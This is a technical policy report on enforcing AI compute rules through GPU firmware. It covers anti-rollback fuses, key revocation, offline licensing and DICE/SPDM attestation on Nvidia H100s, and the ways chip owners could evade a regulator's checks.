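Accepting the flaw is sometimes reasonable. The iPhone 11 contains one of the chips affected in 2026, and the technology site TechSpot reports that Apple will keep updating the phone's software for at least another year. A regulator could likewise accept a flaw in GPUs that are too old to matter much in large training runs, or where on-site audits already provide most of the evidence. But it may also accept a serious flaw because nobody will pay the $3 billion, so the rules should settle who pays for replacements before the chips go on sale.

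## Stopping a return to older firmware

Most firmware flaws are easier to fix than a flaw in the boot ROM because the vendor can release a corrected version. But the faulty version still has a valid signature, so an owner who saved a copy can reinstall it, and secure boot will accept it.

A regulator has to worry about old releases even when they have no flaw. Suppose Nvidia adds a license check in version 12 of its GPU firmware. Version 11 has no such check, still works and carries a valid Nvidia signature. An owner can therefore remove the check by reinstalling version 11, unless the chip blocks that version.

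### How an anti-rollback counter works

The anti-rollback counter makes a chip refuse old firmware releases. The two detailed public descriptions of how it works are CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, which covers Caliptra, and NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, which covers Nvidia's car processors. They describe much the same steps.

1. The vendor writes a security version number into each release, in the part of the file that the signature covers. An owner can't raise the number on an old release without breaking the signature.
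2. At power-on, the code that loads the firmware compares this number with a minimum stored in eFuses. If the number is lower, the chip refuses the release. If it is equal or higher, the release runs.
3. When an authenticated release calls for a higher minimum, the chip sets more fuses. It will never again accept anything older.

A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but not back, so the counter cannot use ordinary binary. Going from 3 to 4 in binary means changing 011 to 100, which would require resetting two fuses. These counters instead use one fuse per step, which takes more fuses but requires no resets. For example, 3 is 00000111 and 4 is 00001111.

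Anyone who could freely raise the minimum firmware version could set it so high that the chip would reject every existing release. In Caliptra, only boot ROM code can set the fuses that store this minimum, and it does so before any updatable firmware runs. On Nvidia's car processors, a later program sets the fuses and can lock them before it starts the operating system.

A firmware update doesn't have to raise the minimum version. For some components, a Caliptra release can carry both its own version number, such as 10, and a lower minimum, such as 7. The owner can then go back to version 7, 8 or 9 until a later release raises the minimum.

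A counter also doesn't stop an owner from updating to a flawed release. If a chip's minimum is 8, it will accept version 10 even after the vendor has found a flaw in 10 and fixed it in 11. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, warns that owners of chips last updated before such a release could exploit its flaw indefinitely. To block version 10, the minimum has to be raised to 11 on each chip separately.

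### When an update fails

A power cut while the chip is setting fuses does little harm. Each step only sets another bit, so an interrupted change can't lower the minimum firmware version, and the chip finishes the change at the next start. CHIPS Alliance recommends storing each bit three times and treating it as set if any copy reads 1, because a fuse is far more likely to get stuck at 0 than to turn into a 1 by itself.

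If new firmware doesn't work, the chip needs another way to start. Nvidia's car processors can keep two copies of their boot software. When one copy fails the version check, the chip can try the other or enter a recovery mode. To keep the spare usable, Nvidia raises the minimum accepted version no higher than the version of the older copy. If one copy is version 12 and the other is version 9, the minimum can't go above 9.

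This rule is sensible for a car, but an owner who wanted to keep version 9 could do so by never updating the spare copy. A regulator should ask whether an AI chip follows the same rule and, if so, require owners to update both copies.

A mistaken increase in the minimum version is permanent. The only remedy is another release numbered at or above the new minimum, so the vendor has to be able to produce one quickly. The minimum also stays with a chip when it is resold.

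Another Caliptra fuse, meant for development and manufacturing, turns off rollback protection altogether. CHIPS Alliance tells manufacturers never to set it on production chips and recommends that the boot ROM enforce this. An auditor should confirm that the boot ROM in the finished chip does so.

### Revoking a signing key

A counter cannot stop someone who has stolen the vendor's signing key, because the thief can give malicious firmware any version number. The vendor has to revoke the key instead, which makes the chip reject everything signed with it, including legitimate firmware. The chip must already trust a replacement key, and the vendor must use that key to re-sign any releases customers still need.

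Changing keys is disruptive even when nobody has stolen one. NVIDIA planned to sign all releases for its BlueField-3 network card from February 2026 under a newer Microsoft certificate authority. Customers had to make sure their servers trusted the new authority, or part of the card's firmware might not load at startup. Raising a counter affects only old releases, so it is the better response to an ordinary flaw.

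A chip can lose key revocation but keep rollback protection, as happened with the Ampere cards that NVIDIA sold without an external root-of-trust chip. For its network cards, NVIDIA also provides a list of forbidden firmware versions, which can be included in a firmware file. Such a list could block one bad release without blocking the good releases before it, but only on cards that have received the list.

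### What is known about Nvidia's data-center GPUs

NVIDIA's (2024) product brief for the H100 NVL, a plug-in version of the H100, lists rollback protection and key revocation among the functions of the external root-of-trust chip. That chip protects the GPU's flash memory. But the firmware for the GPU System Processor, where a license check would probably go, normally comes from the driver and doesn't pass through that memory. A regulator therefore needs a counter inside the GPU that covers this firmware too.

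Public driver code shows that at least some Nvidia GPUs have their own version fuses. In the Linux kernel's *fwsec.rs*, the driver reads a version number from the GPU's fuses and looks in a firmware file for the signature made for that version. If the file has no such signature, the driver stops. Nvidia could therefore retire an old file by raising the fuse value to a version the file has no signature for.

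A check in the driver does little to stop a return to older firmware, because the owner can rewrite the driver. The GPU itself would have to check the signature against the fuse, and comments in Radix Linux's copy of the driver indicate that it does. The file format has room for only sixteen signature versions. However, this start-up method seems specific to GPUs older than Hopper, so the evidence about the H100 is only indirect.

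The most specific statement about Hopper concerns HGX, Nvidia's server board with up to eight GPUs. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* tells users of the company's confidential-computing features that rollback to HGX Hopper firmware 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported" once they have installed 1.8.0 or later. This could mean that fuses block the older firmware, or just that Nvidia won't help a customer who reinstalls it.

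Returning to older firmware is a normal part of maintenance on these machines. NVIDIA's April 2024 firmware guide for the DGX H100, a complete server, has a chapter called "Forcing a Firmware Downgrade", and so does the 2026 edition. The machines could allow downgrades and still use a counter, since many releases may share the same security version. A regulator could test whether an H100 blocks a downgrade by installing version 1.8.0 and then trying to return to 1.7.1. It should repeat the test with the driver's firmware, and on boards with and without the external chip.

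### Petrie's offline licensing design

Petrie's design is a firmware update that stops a chip from computing unless it has an unused license. The regulator signs each license for a set number of clock cycles. The owner can send the chips' IDs to the regulator by email or through a website and copy the licenses back, so the chips don't need an internet connection.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track running time closely. The count doesn't show what the chip is computing, which keeps the design simple. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. In the best case, the firmware could reach new and existing chips within a year, while better-protected hardware would take two to four years.

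Petrie also lists the hardware features that the design needs.

| Feature | Purpose | Importance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | Keep out altered firmware and old versions without the license check | High |
| Permanent memory that an attacker can't easily change | Record used licenses and hold the chip's ID | High, unless the chip requests a new license at every start |
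| Attestation of the counter and of license use | Show that old firmware can't return and that the owner isn't hoarding licenses | Medium |
| Several meters of chip usage | Make it harder to falsify the count by physical interference | Medium |
| Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing | Reveal physical attacks, or destroy the chip during one | Medium |

Petrie infers from the H100 NVL brief that the H100 has both features of high importance, because rollback protection needs secure memory for the minimum version. But this shows only that there is room for one small number, possibly in the external chip. A license check also needs spare space that the GPU's own firmware can write to, and Petrie acknowledges that nobody outside Nvidia knows how much of it there is.

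Attesting the counter's value deserves a higher rating for chips already in use. An owner could install version 12, send the regulator a report that version 12 is running, and then go back to version 11. The report would have been true when the chip signed it, but only the counter's value could have shown that the chip would refuse version 11 from then on. Petrie asks for this value in the report and hopes that vendors can add it if it isn't there already. It matters less for new chips, because the factory can raise the counter before sale.

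### How long 64 fuses would last

Each increase in the minimum uses up a fuse, and so does each license if the chip records used licenses the same way. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. For B fuses, with each bit stored c times, the supply lasts

years = B / (c × (security releases per year + licenses per year))

The table assumes 64 fuses and four security releases a year. In practice, designers would divide the fuses between two counters, one for firmware and one for licenses, because a shared counter would raise the minimum firmware version with every license.

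| Licenses per chip | Steps used each year | One fuse per step | Three fuses per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 16 years | 5.3 years |
| Yearly | 5 | 12.8 years | 4.3 years |
| Quarterly | 8 | 8 years | 2.7 years |
| Monthly | 16 | 4 years | 1.3 years |

GPU firmware alone probably gets fewer than four security releases a year. NVIDIA lists four DGX H100 firmware releases in 2025, but these cover the whole server. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide* lists the GPU package as version 1.9.0 in both *Version 26.03.2* and *Version 26.07.2*, which was released about four months later. The number of fuse bits reserved for firmware versions also varies. Caliptra has 128 for its own main firmware, while NVIDIA's car processors have 16 or 32 for each component that owners can update.

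When a firmware counter runs out, a Caliptra chip keeps enforcing the highest minimum version but can't block any later release, so the owner can still run firmware with the next flaw. Running out is worse for a license counter, because the chip must then either stop working for good or start accepting licenses it has already used.

Restarts could use up the fuses much faster than the table suggests. In Petrie's design, the chip loses the rest of its current license when the power goes off, so it needs a new one at every power-on. Petrie proposes larger licenses to save fuses, but these don't help if the chip keeps restarting. A server that lost power once a week would use 52 licenses a year, and with the four security releases, 64 fuses would last less than 14 months.

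Petrie's alternative ties the license to random data that the chip generates at each start. This avoids the problem because recording licenses takes no fuses, which leaves all 64 for firmware versions. The owner has to contact the regulator after every restart, but this is still the better design for a chip with few spare fuses.

### Owners who never install the first update

A GPU sold last year has firmware without the license check, and its minimum version setting still allows that firmware to run. If the owner never installs the update, the GPU keeps working as before.

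Some owners run old firmware unintentionally, so a regulator can't treat every old version as evidence of cheating. In the Nvidia forum thread *Firmware update on H100 GPU*, two customers found that their firmware was too old for confidential-computing mode and had to ask for help getting the newer version. One eventually got it from their vendor.

Petrie wants governments to mandate the update where they can. Elsewhere, owners might have to install it to keep their warranty or to retain the US Commerce Department's "presumption of approval" for future chip purchases. Vendors can also tie useful features to new firmware. NVIDIA already requires HGX firmware 1.8.0 or later for confidential-computing mode on the H100.

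These incentives should work well on a cloud company that plans to buy the next generation of GPUs. But they give someone with smuggled GPUs almost no reason to install the update, because that person has no warranty or export approval to lose and can train models without confidential-computing mode. The update would therefore put license checks mainly on chips whose owners already obey the law, although catching smuggled chips is one of the design's main purposes.

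The update could still help inspectors find the GPUs that haven't installed it. Suppose a regulator has 100,000 GPUs on its register and sets a deadline for each to attest to the new minimum version. If 92,000 do, inspectors only have to look for the remaining 8,000, some of which will be broken or in storage. This depends on the register being accurate, and on each GPU signing with its own key so that one updated GPU can't be used to attest for the rest.

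The problem also shrinks as newer chips arrive. If 100,000 GPUs never take the update and the vendor sells 100,000 protected ones each year, the unprotected GPUs make up a quarter of the total after three years, and they will be slower than the newest models. A regulator who wants reliable licensing should therefore concentrate on getting the check and the raised counter into new GPUs before they leave the factory.

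### Why an owner may need to go back

Honest owners have good reasons to return to an older version. HGX Hopper firmware 1.6.0 increased the risk that a GPU would disappear from its server's internal connection when the power was switched off and on. NVIDIA fixed this in 1.7.0. If 1.6.0 had also raised the minimum version, its users would have had to accept the higher risk until 1.7.0 came out. Updates can also fail. NVIDIA's 2024 guide for the DGX H100 lists failed upgrades and downgrades as a known issue.

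A new version can also be slower. NVIDIA's August 2025 notes report a slowdown of up to 10% with one version of its software library for communication between GPUs, in the mode that protects eight Hopper GPUs together. At 10%, a company with 10,000 GPUs would lose the equivalent of 1,000 of them. This was ordinary software, so customers could choose another version. If firmware that had raised the counter had a similar fault, customers couldn't return to the older version and would have to wait for NVIDIA to release a fix.

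The time an update takes is a weaker objection. NVIDIA estimates that updating the part of a DGX H100 that holds the main processors takes 85 minutes, about 0.2% of a month. Owners can also update during planned maintenance.

Some vendors let the customer decide whether to block older firmware. Intel advises owners of its network adapters to raise the minimum version only if they are certain they won't need an earlier one. oneAPI's *Firmware Security Version*, which describes a programming interface for controlling devices, includes a command that lets the user set the minimum. Nvidia's car processors have an opt-in fuse for the companies that build them into products. These arrangements suit someone protecting their own equipment, but a regulated owner could keep the old firmware available by never opting in.

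A fair compromise would be to release new firmware first and raise the minimum version later, perhaps after 60 days without serious faults. Caliptra's separate version numbers allow this. Owners could reinstall the old firmware during those 60 days, so the regulator would have to tolerate the old flaw a little longer. The regulator should be able to shorten the period when someone is already exploiting the flaw.

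The vendor could also add the security fix to the last stable release and give the result a new version number. An owner with a performance problem usually needs only the old version's behavior, which this release would keep. Nvidia would have to maintain and test two lines of firmware for a while, which is reasonable to ask if its customers can no longer return to older firmware on their own.

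## Reporting what firmware is running

A regulator can't see from outside which firmware a chip has started, so it needs a report from the chip. Two industry standards cover most of the reporting process. DICE gives a chip a signing key that depends on its firmware, and SPDM defines the messages another party uses to request a report. Nvidia's GPUs use SPDM and something close to DICE.

### A key that depends on the firmware

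In the simple form of measured boot described earlier, a chip keeps firmware hashes in a register. DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, also mixes each hash into the secrets the chip uses to make its keys. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, wrote the standard for components without access to a separate security chip.

The chip starts with its device secret from the factory, U. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) offers two formulas for the first step. The stronger one is

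C0 = HMAC(U, H(F0))

where F0 is the first firmware that the chip measures and C0 is the secret that F0 receives. HMAC is a hash function that takes a key. Nobody can compute C0 without knowing U, and nobody can work backward from C0 to U. The other formula hashes U and H(F0) together, which protects U less well.

Most chips load several pieces of firmware in turn. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a detailed guide to implementing the standard, repeats the calculation for each one. Leaving out the inputs other than code, the next two steps are

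C1 = KDF(C0, H(F1))

C2 = KDF(C1, H(F2))

where KDF is a key-derivation function, which does the same job here as HMAC. At each step, the code that is already running does four things.

1. It hashes the next piece of firmware and computes that firmware's secret.
2. It derives a key pair from the new secret.
3. It signs a certificate for the new public key with its own private key. The certificate also contains the firmware's hash.
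4. It erases or locks its own secret, then starts the next firmware and hands over the new secret and certificate.

The last step prevents later firmware from using an earlier secret. At the factory, the vendor certifies the public key derived from U, so a verifier can follow the certificate chain from the vendor to the last firmware that started.

### What one changed byte does

Suppose an owner changes one byte of F1. The values below are invented and shortened.

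| | Approved F1 | F1 with one byte changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H(F0) | 51c8 | 51c8 |
| C0 | a207 | a207 |
| H(F1) | 7e02 | b94d |
| C1 | 3fa0 | e6b7 |
| Public key from C1 | 88d1 | 0c5f |
| Certificate signed by F0 | Key 88d1 belongs to firmware 7e02 | Key 0c5f belongs to firmware b94d |

If the owner sends the verifier the new certificate, the verifier rejects the report because b94d isn't among its reference values. The owner could instead send a certificate saved from an earlier start with the approved firmware. The verifier would then request a signature that matches key 88d1. Making that signature requires the old C1, but the altered firmware received a different secret, so the signature check fails.

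On a chip with secure boot, the altered F1 should never start. DICE is useful when an owner has bypassed secure boot, or when the chip still accepts an old signed version.

The result is only as reliable as the code that measures the firmware. An owner who takes control of F0 while it runs can compute the secret for the approved F1 and give it to an altered F1. An owner who controls the boot ROM can do the same for F0. The Trusted Computing Group also lets a manufacturer update the DICE code, and nothing measures those updates. A regulator should ask whether this code is permanent and, if it isn't, who can sign a new version.

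Firmware can also leak its secret. If version 10 of F1 has a flaw that exposes C1, the owner can copy C1 to any computer and sign reports that appear to come from that chip running version 10. Version 11 produces a new C1, which the owner can't compute without C0, so the regulator can recover by rejecting every report for version 10. If C0 leaks, replacing F1 doesn't help, and the vendor has to replace F0. If U leaks, no firmware update can make that chip's reports trustworthy again.

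In Google's profile, the inputs used to calculate the chip's key include its code, security settings, the public key that secure boot trusts, and whether the chip is in normal, debug or recovery mode. A regulator could ask for the setting that turns on a license check to be included too, so that switching it off would change the key.

The profile also allows a hidden input that appears in no certificate. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft for public comment, seems to rule this out, because it requires every input to appear in the chip's evidence. The draft's rule is better for a regulator, who could otherwise see that a key had changed but not find out why.

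### The messages in an SPDM exchange

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) comes from DMTF, which writes standards for managing computer equipment. ISO/IEC published it as an international standard in February 2026, under the title *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026), so a law can cite it by number.

In DMTF's *SPDM Specification*, the requester is the party that asks and the responder is the device that answers. A full exchange usually goes in this order.

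1. **Version and capabilities.** The two sides find a version of the protocol that both support. The requester learns what the device can do, and they settle on cryptographic algorithms.
2. **Certificates.** The device sends a hash of each certificate chain it holds. If the requester already has a matching copy, it can skip the download. Otherwise it fetches the chain and checks it against a root certificate that it trusts.
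3. **Challenge.** The requester sends a nonce, a random number for one-time use. The device signs its answer with the private key that belongs to the last certificate in the chain.
4. **Measurements.** The device reports its firmware and settings, usually as hashes, and can sign them.
5. **Session keys.** The two sides agree on keys that protect their later messages.

The nonce stops an owner from replaying an old report, but only if it is unpredictable. If a regulator used the date as the nonce, an owner could have the chip sign a year of daily reports in advance and then install different firmware.

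The device adds its own random number so that the requester can't choose exactly what the device signs. Otherwise someone might trick the device into signing data that has a meaning elsewhere, such as a certificate. The signature also covers the earlier messages in the exchange, so it won't match if someone between the two sides altered those messages to force the use of a weaker algorithm.

SPDM fits well with DICE. In one of SPDM's certificate arrangements, a permanent device key signs certificates for other keys, and those keys can depend on firmware hashes. Firmware updates don't change the permanent key, so a regulator's chip registry should record that key.

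A rule that a chip must "support SPDM" would guarantee little, because the challenge, the measurements and the session keys are all optional. NVIDIA (2025) lists eight SPDM commands for some of its network devices, which cover certificates, a challenge and measurements, but not session keys. The devices use version 1.1 of the protocol, although DMTF has published version 1.4. These commands would be enough for a firmware report, but a regulator who wanted to send the device encrypted orders would need something more. The rule should therefore name the functions it requires, starting with signed measurements.

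### Nvidia's procedure for the H100

Gu and colleagues also recorded how a customer checks an H100. The GPU and its driver open an SPDM session early in start-up and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The customer checks the GPU's report only after that. This order is safe if the customer waits for the result before sending any data.

1. The verifier's software collects the five certificates in the GPU's chain. Those for the attestation key and the device identity key come from the GPU, and the driver supplies the other three. The software replaces the driver's copy of the root with its own, so a tampered driver can't supply a false chain.
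2. It checks the signatures and asks Nvidia's revocation service whether any certificate in the chain has been withdrawn.
3. It requests the report and checks the signature on it. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the driver and firmware versions.
4. It uses those version details to download the matching reference values from Nvidia. They come in signed files called reference integrity manifests, or RIMs, each with its own certificate chain.
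5. It compares the records with the values that the RIMs allow. One mismatch is enough to fail the GPU. If everything matches, the customer can mark the GPU ready for work.

The software looks up reference values for whichever version the GPU reports, so an old release with a known flaw will still match. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* says the revocation service also covers the certificates that sign RIMs, so Nvidia can withdraw a RIM. Until it does, a pass shows only that the firmware is genuine, so the regulator needs its own list of versions recent enough to accept. The Trusted Computing Group's draft provides a more direct method. It lets a revocation list name a firmware version, which invalidates every certificate that contains that version.

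It isn't always clear what a record covers. In the Nvidia forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that verification still passed after they changed the part of the driver that runs on the host. The most likely explanation is that the "driver" records cover the GPU firmware that comes with the driver but not the driver's host software. A regulator who took the label literally would read a pass as showing that the whole driver was unaltered. This is another reason to put a license check in the GPU's firmware.

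### How closely the H100 follows DICE

The H100's attestation key closely resembles a DICE key because it depends on certain firmware measurements as well as a fused secret. If a firmware change alters one of those measurements, the GPU gets a different attestation key.

Public documents don't give the formula, list the measurements that go into it, or specify whether the GPU locks the fused secret before any updatable firmware starts, as DICE requires. Only one certificate in the chain belongs to a firmware-dependent key, so the GPU may perform a single DICE-like step where Google's profile would have several. NVIDIA includes DICE in a glossary for its network equipment, but that doesn't show whether its GPUs use it.

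Knowing which measurements the attestation key is derived from would help a regulator judge how much damage a failure of secure boot could do. If the key depends only on the hash of the GPU System Processor's loader, it would stay the same when an owner gets an altered main program to run. If the altered program could also use that key, it could sign a report with the approved hashes in all 64 records. If the key also depends on the main program's hash, the altered program would change the key, and the approved one would no longer be available. Nvidia could disclose which measurements are used by publishing a page of formulas, without revealing any secrets.

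### When the regulator does the checking

Nvidia's verification software normally runs in the customer's own virtual machine, where a regulated owner could alter it to show a pass. A regulator should run the software on its own computers and require the owner to forward the GPU's certificates and signed report. The owner can withhold these but can't alter them without invalidating a signature. The regulator should also check whether a GPU will produce a report when confidential-computing mode is off, since Gu and colleagues studied attestation as part of that mode.

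Nvidia offers three arrangements, and it supplies the reference values and the revocation information in all of them.

| Arrangement | Who compares the report with the reference values | Nvidia's data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia's cloud service | Nvidia | Live |
| Local verifier | Whoever runs the software | Live |
| Trust Outpost, a server at the customer's site | The customer's site | Stored copy |

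Nvidia's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends NRAS, the company's cloud service, in its title. This suits a customer worried about a compromised server, because the service returns a signed result. A regulator would do better with the local verifier, which would let it examine and keep the evidence behind each result. However, Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the local verifier still contacts Nvidia for reference values and revocation status. Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, can also check Nvidia GPUs locally, but it gets the same two kinds of data from Nvidia.

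Nvidia's reference values therefore decide what counts as approved firmware. If the company published values for a release without the regulator's license check, a GPU running that release would pass. The regulator could instead make its own reference values. It would install an approved release on a GPU in its possession, save the 64 records and compare other GPUs' records with them. Some records might differ for harmless reasons, such as a different board or setting, so it would need a sample GPU for each configuration. A match would only show that two GPUs run the same firmware. Someone would still have to review the source code to judge whether the firmware does what the regulator wants.

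The revocation service is harder to replace, because Nvidia is usually the first to learn that one of its factories has lost a signing key. A regulator can keep a second list of GPUs it distrusts for its own reasons, such as reported theft, but it can't make Nvidia revoke a certificate. A regulator outside the United States would also have to accept that Nvidia could make every GPU in the regulator's country fail the check, perhaps on the US government's orders.

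Nvidia says in a privacy notice that when someone uses these services, it collects IP addresses and details that uniquely identify the GPU. A regulator's queries could therefore reveal to Nvidia which GPUs it was investigating. The same records might help to trace a smuggled GPU if its owner had used the services. However, an IP address is weak evidence of location, and a careful smuggler wouldn't contact Nvidia.

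A regulator would also have to treat errors differently than a customer would. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users whose report contains the wrong nonce to try again, with the same driver version or another one. For a customer, the cause is most likely a software fault. But a replayed report would cause the same error, so a regulator should record each case and look for owners who have many.

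### Checking a GPU that has no connection

A GPU can be attested without an internet connection. Someone could carry the regulator's nonce into an isolated data center as a file and carry the signed report out, and the regulator would check it on its own connected computers. A live connection is necessary only if the report is verified inside the isolated site, as it would be for a customer working there. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* presents Trust Outpost as the solution for such sites. It stores reference values and revocation data locally, and customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it.

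Stored reference values stay accurate because the correct hashes for a given release never change, but stored revocation data can go out of date. If a site refreshes its copy every 30 days and Nvidia revokes a stolen factory key the day after a refresh, a fake GPU certified with that key can pass as genuine for another 29 days. According to a page on the IETF's wiki, Nvidia's reference-value service doesn't tell clients how long to keep a copy, so each client applies its own rule. A regulator should set a maximum age for all of this data, perhaps a day for connected sites and a week for isolated ones.

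An owner who controls the network could also replay an old reply from the revocation service. A nonce in the request prevents this, but NVIDIA lists it as optional, and the sample command in its documentation omits it and doesn't verify the reply. The sample is acceptable for a demonstration, but a regulator shouldn't copy it. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the verification result records whether the nonce in the revocation reply matched, so a regulator can reject any result without a match.

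A regulator that writes its own software will also have to handle more than one reference file format. The H100's driver manifest uses an older format called SWID. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* uses a draft of a newer format, CoRIM, for network devices and warns that this may change once the standard is final.

### Which chip signed, and when

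The certificate chain ties a report to one device identity key. Nvidia's procedure accepts any genuine GPU, because a customer mainly needs to know that the GPU isn't a fake. A regulator also has to check in its register that the key belongs to the GPU it asked about. If a data center has 10,000 registered GPUs, the regulator should expect signatures from 10,000 different keys.

The nonce establishes that the GPU signed the report after the regulator sent the challenge, and the reply's arrival time establishes the latest it could have signed. If owners have a week to reply, they can switch to the approved firmware, have the GPU sign the report, and switch back. To prevent this, the regulator has to send challenges without warning and set a deadline shorter than the time it takes to change firmware and restart.

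Suppose a GPU runs unapproved firmware for a share s of the time, and the regulator sends k challenges at random moments. The chance that every challenge arrives while the approved firmware is running is

(1 − s)^k

If the GPU runs unapproved firmware 10% of the time, 30 challenges have about a 4% chance of missing it. If it does so half the time, five challenges have about a 3% chance of missing it. An owner may choose not to answer a challenge that arrives while unapproved firmware is running, so the regulator has to count missed replies. Honest owners will miss some because of repairs and network faults, but a GPU that misses a third of its challenges warrants an on-site inspection.

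An isolated data center can't answer a challenge within minutes if someone has to carry the files. The regulator would then need either the anti-rollback counter's value in the report or an inspector who delivers the challenge in person and waits for the answer.

A fresh signature can also cover an old measurement. If a GPU started in March and answers a challenge in November, the hashes may date from March. The Trusted Computing Group recommends that evidence include the period in which a change could have gone unnoticed. Because the H100 is supposed to lock its firmware after loading, a hash from March should still describe the firmware in November, but it doesn't show what the GPU has computed since.

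### Which machine the GPU is in

The H100's report identifies the GPU and its firmware and driver versions. Gu and colleagues describe nothing in it that identifies the server. The server's main processor produces a separate report about itself, and according to Intel, trust in the GPU depends on the protected environment on that processor.

In October 2025, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) showed that someone could present a valid GPU report from one computer as if it came from another.

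The processor makers don't intend to defend against this kind of physical attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protected virtual machines. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the research doesn't change the company's earlier position, which matches AMD's. SecurityWeek notes that both companies responded the same way to two earlier attacks. This position makes sense for cloud computing, where customers can choose a provider with well-guarded buildings, but a regulator can't rely on guards who work for the owner.

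Moving a report does more damage to what a regulator can learn about location and workloads than about identity and firmware. If every GPU has its own key in the register, moving a report can't make one GPU count as two, and the report still gives that GPU's firmware correctly. But an owner could make a GPU appear to be in an approved server when it is in another building, or make a job appear to have run with protections that it didn't have.

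To tie a report to a machine, the GPU and the main processor would both have to sign a value that only they share. Let N be the regulator's nonce and T a hash of the messages the processor and the GPU exchanged to set up their session keys.

- The GPU signs N, T and its firmware records.
- The main processor signs N, T and the measurements of its own software.

The regulator accepts the pair only if N and T match in both. N alone isn't enough, because an owner can forward it to a GPU anywhere in the world. The GPU must also compute T from its own session, because an owner could falsify a value supplied from outside. SPDM already has both sides keep a record of their messages, so the GPU's part might need only new firmware, though Nvidia would have to confirm that.

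This binding fails if the owner has extracted the main processor's signing key. The owner could then use an ordinary computer to pose as the approved processor, open a session with a distant GPU and obtain two reports with the same T. So the regulator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the processor's key. The regulator could time the GPU's reply to a location challenge, or have inspectors record which GPU is in which server and seal the servers' cases.

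Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services have responded by checking that hardware is in a secure cloud facility or by accepting only specific processors known to be in safe places. A regulator could keep a similar list, but its own inspectors would have to decide which places are safe.

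## What a boot report leaves unknown about later computation

If a GPU returns a fresh report, signed with the right key, and every hash in it matches approved firmware, the regulator knows which code the GPU loaded when it last started. The report doesn't show whether that code has changed since, or what programs the owner has run on the GPU.

### One report for training and for weather

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations shows how much this leaves out. Suppose an owner has 10,000 GPUs, each performing an effective 4×10^14 operations per second, which is about 40% of an H100's peak speed in a common training format. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so together they perform

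10,000 × 4×10^14 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04×10^25 operations

The owner could use those 30 days in very different ways.

| Use of the 10,000 GPUs | Operations that go into any one model | Firmware report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One training run | 1.04×10^25 | Approved |
| Ten unrelated training runs of equal size | 1.04×10^24 | Approved |
| Weather simulation | None | Approved |
| Nothing | None | Approved |

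Only the single training run crosses the threshold, but the hashes can be identical in all four cases. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a developer who claims to use 80% of a data center to serve customers and 20% for training, but uses all of it to train one model. In this example, the same lie would reduce the declared total to about 2×10^24 operations, and the firmware reports would contain no evidence against it.

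### What can happen after start-up

An owner might exploit a flaw in the firmware while it is running. Nvidia's hardware is supposed to prevent changes to loaded firmware until the next reset, but firmware also relies on data that changes constantly. If a license check reads the remaining allowance from memory, an attacker could get around it by changing that number, without altering the code. In *GPUBreach* (2026), University of Toronto researchers showed that a program running on an Nvidia GPU could corrupt the GPU's memory and gain access to data and code it should not have been able to reach. This work concerns cards with GDDR6 memory, not data-center parts such as the H100, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, the team's later tests found no memory errors of this kind on HBM, although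 the article left open whether the older A100 could be at risk.

Settings can also change after a boot report. Gu and colleagues note that someone can reach an H100's configuration through software on the server or through the baseboard management controller, a small processor for remote maintenance. A change to confidential-computing mode waits for a reset, after which the regulator can ask for a new report. If a change to another setting takes effect immediately, the earlier report is out of date. A regulator should therefore require any change to a setting that affects a license check or a usage counter to wait for a reset and appear in the report.

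The owner supplies the programs that do the actual computing. On Nvidia's GPUs, these usually run through CUDA, the company's programming platform. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that in confidential-computing mode, CUDA programs can run only after attestation succeeds, so the GPU signs its report before the first program starts.

The last gap comes from spreading work across many chips. Each GPU in the example performs about 10^21 operations, a ten-thousandth of the total. Petrie and Aarne note that a single accelerator may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. A regulator has to know what data passes between the GPUs to tell whether 10,000 of them are training one model or a hundred. The GPUs may not be in the same place. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

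### Asking for the report again

Repeated attestation is the cheapest remedy, because the GPU can already sign reports. It adds almost nothing to the trusted base, the set of parts that must work correctly for the regulator's conclusion to hold. But the new signature may cover an old measurement. In RFC Editor's *RFC 9334*, which sets out the IETF's attestation architecture, the verifier can estimate a reported value's age by adding two periods:

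age = time since the verifier sent the nonce + age of the value when the chip signed it

The chip has to supply the second period, so its clock joins the trusted base.

A forced restart would produce a new measurement and clear any tampering that existed only in memory, but the owner could repeat the attack after every restart. If restarting a training run took 20 minutes a day, the owner would lose 1.4% of the available time, equivalent to losing about 140 of the 10,000 GPUs. Alternatively, a separate processor inside the GPU could keep hashing the firmware as it runs. This might detect altered code but not an altered allowance or counter, because those values change in normal use and have no fixed hash to match.

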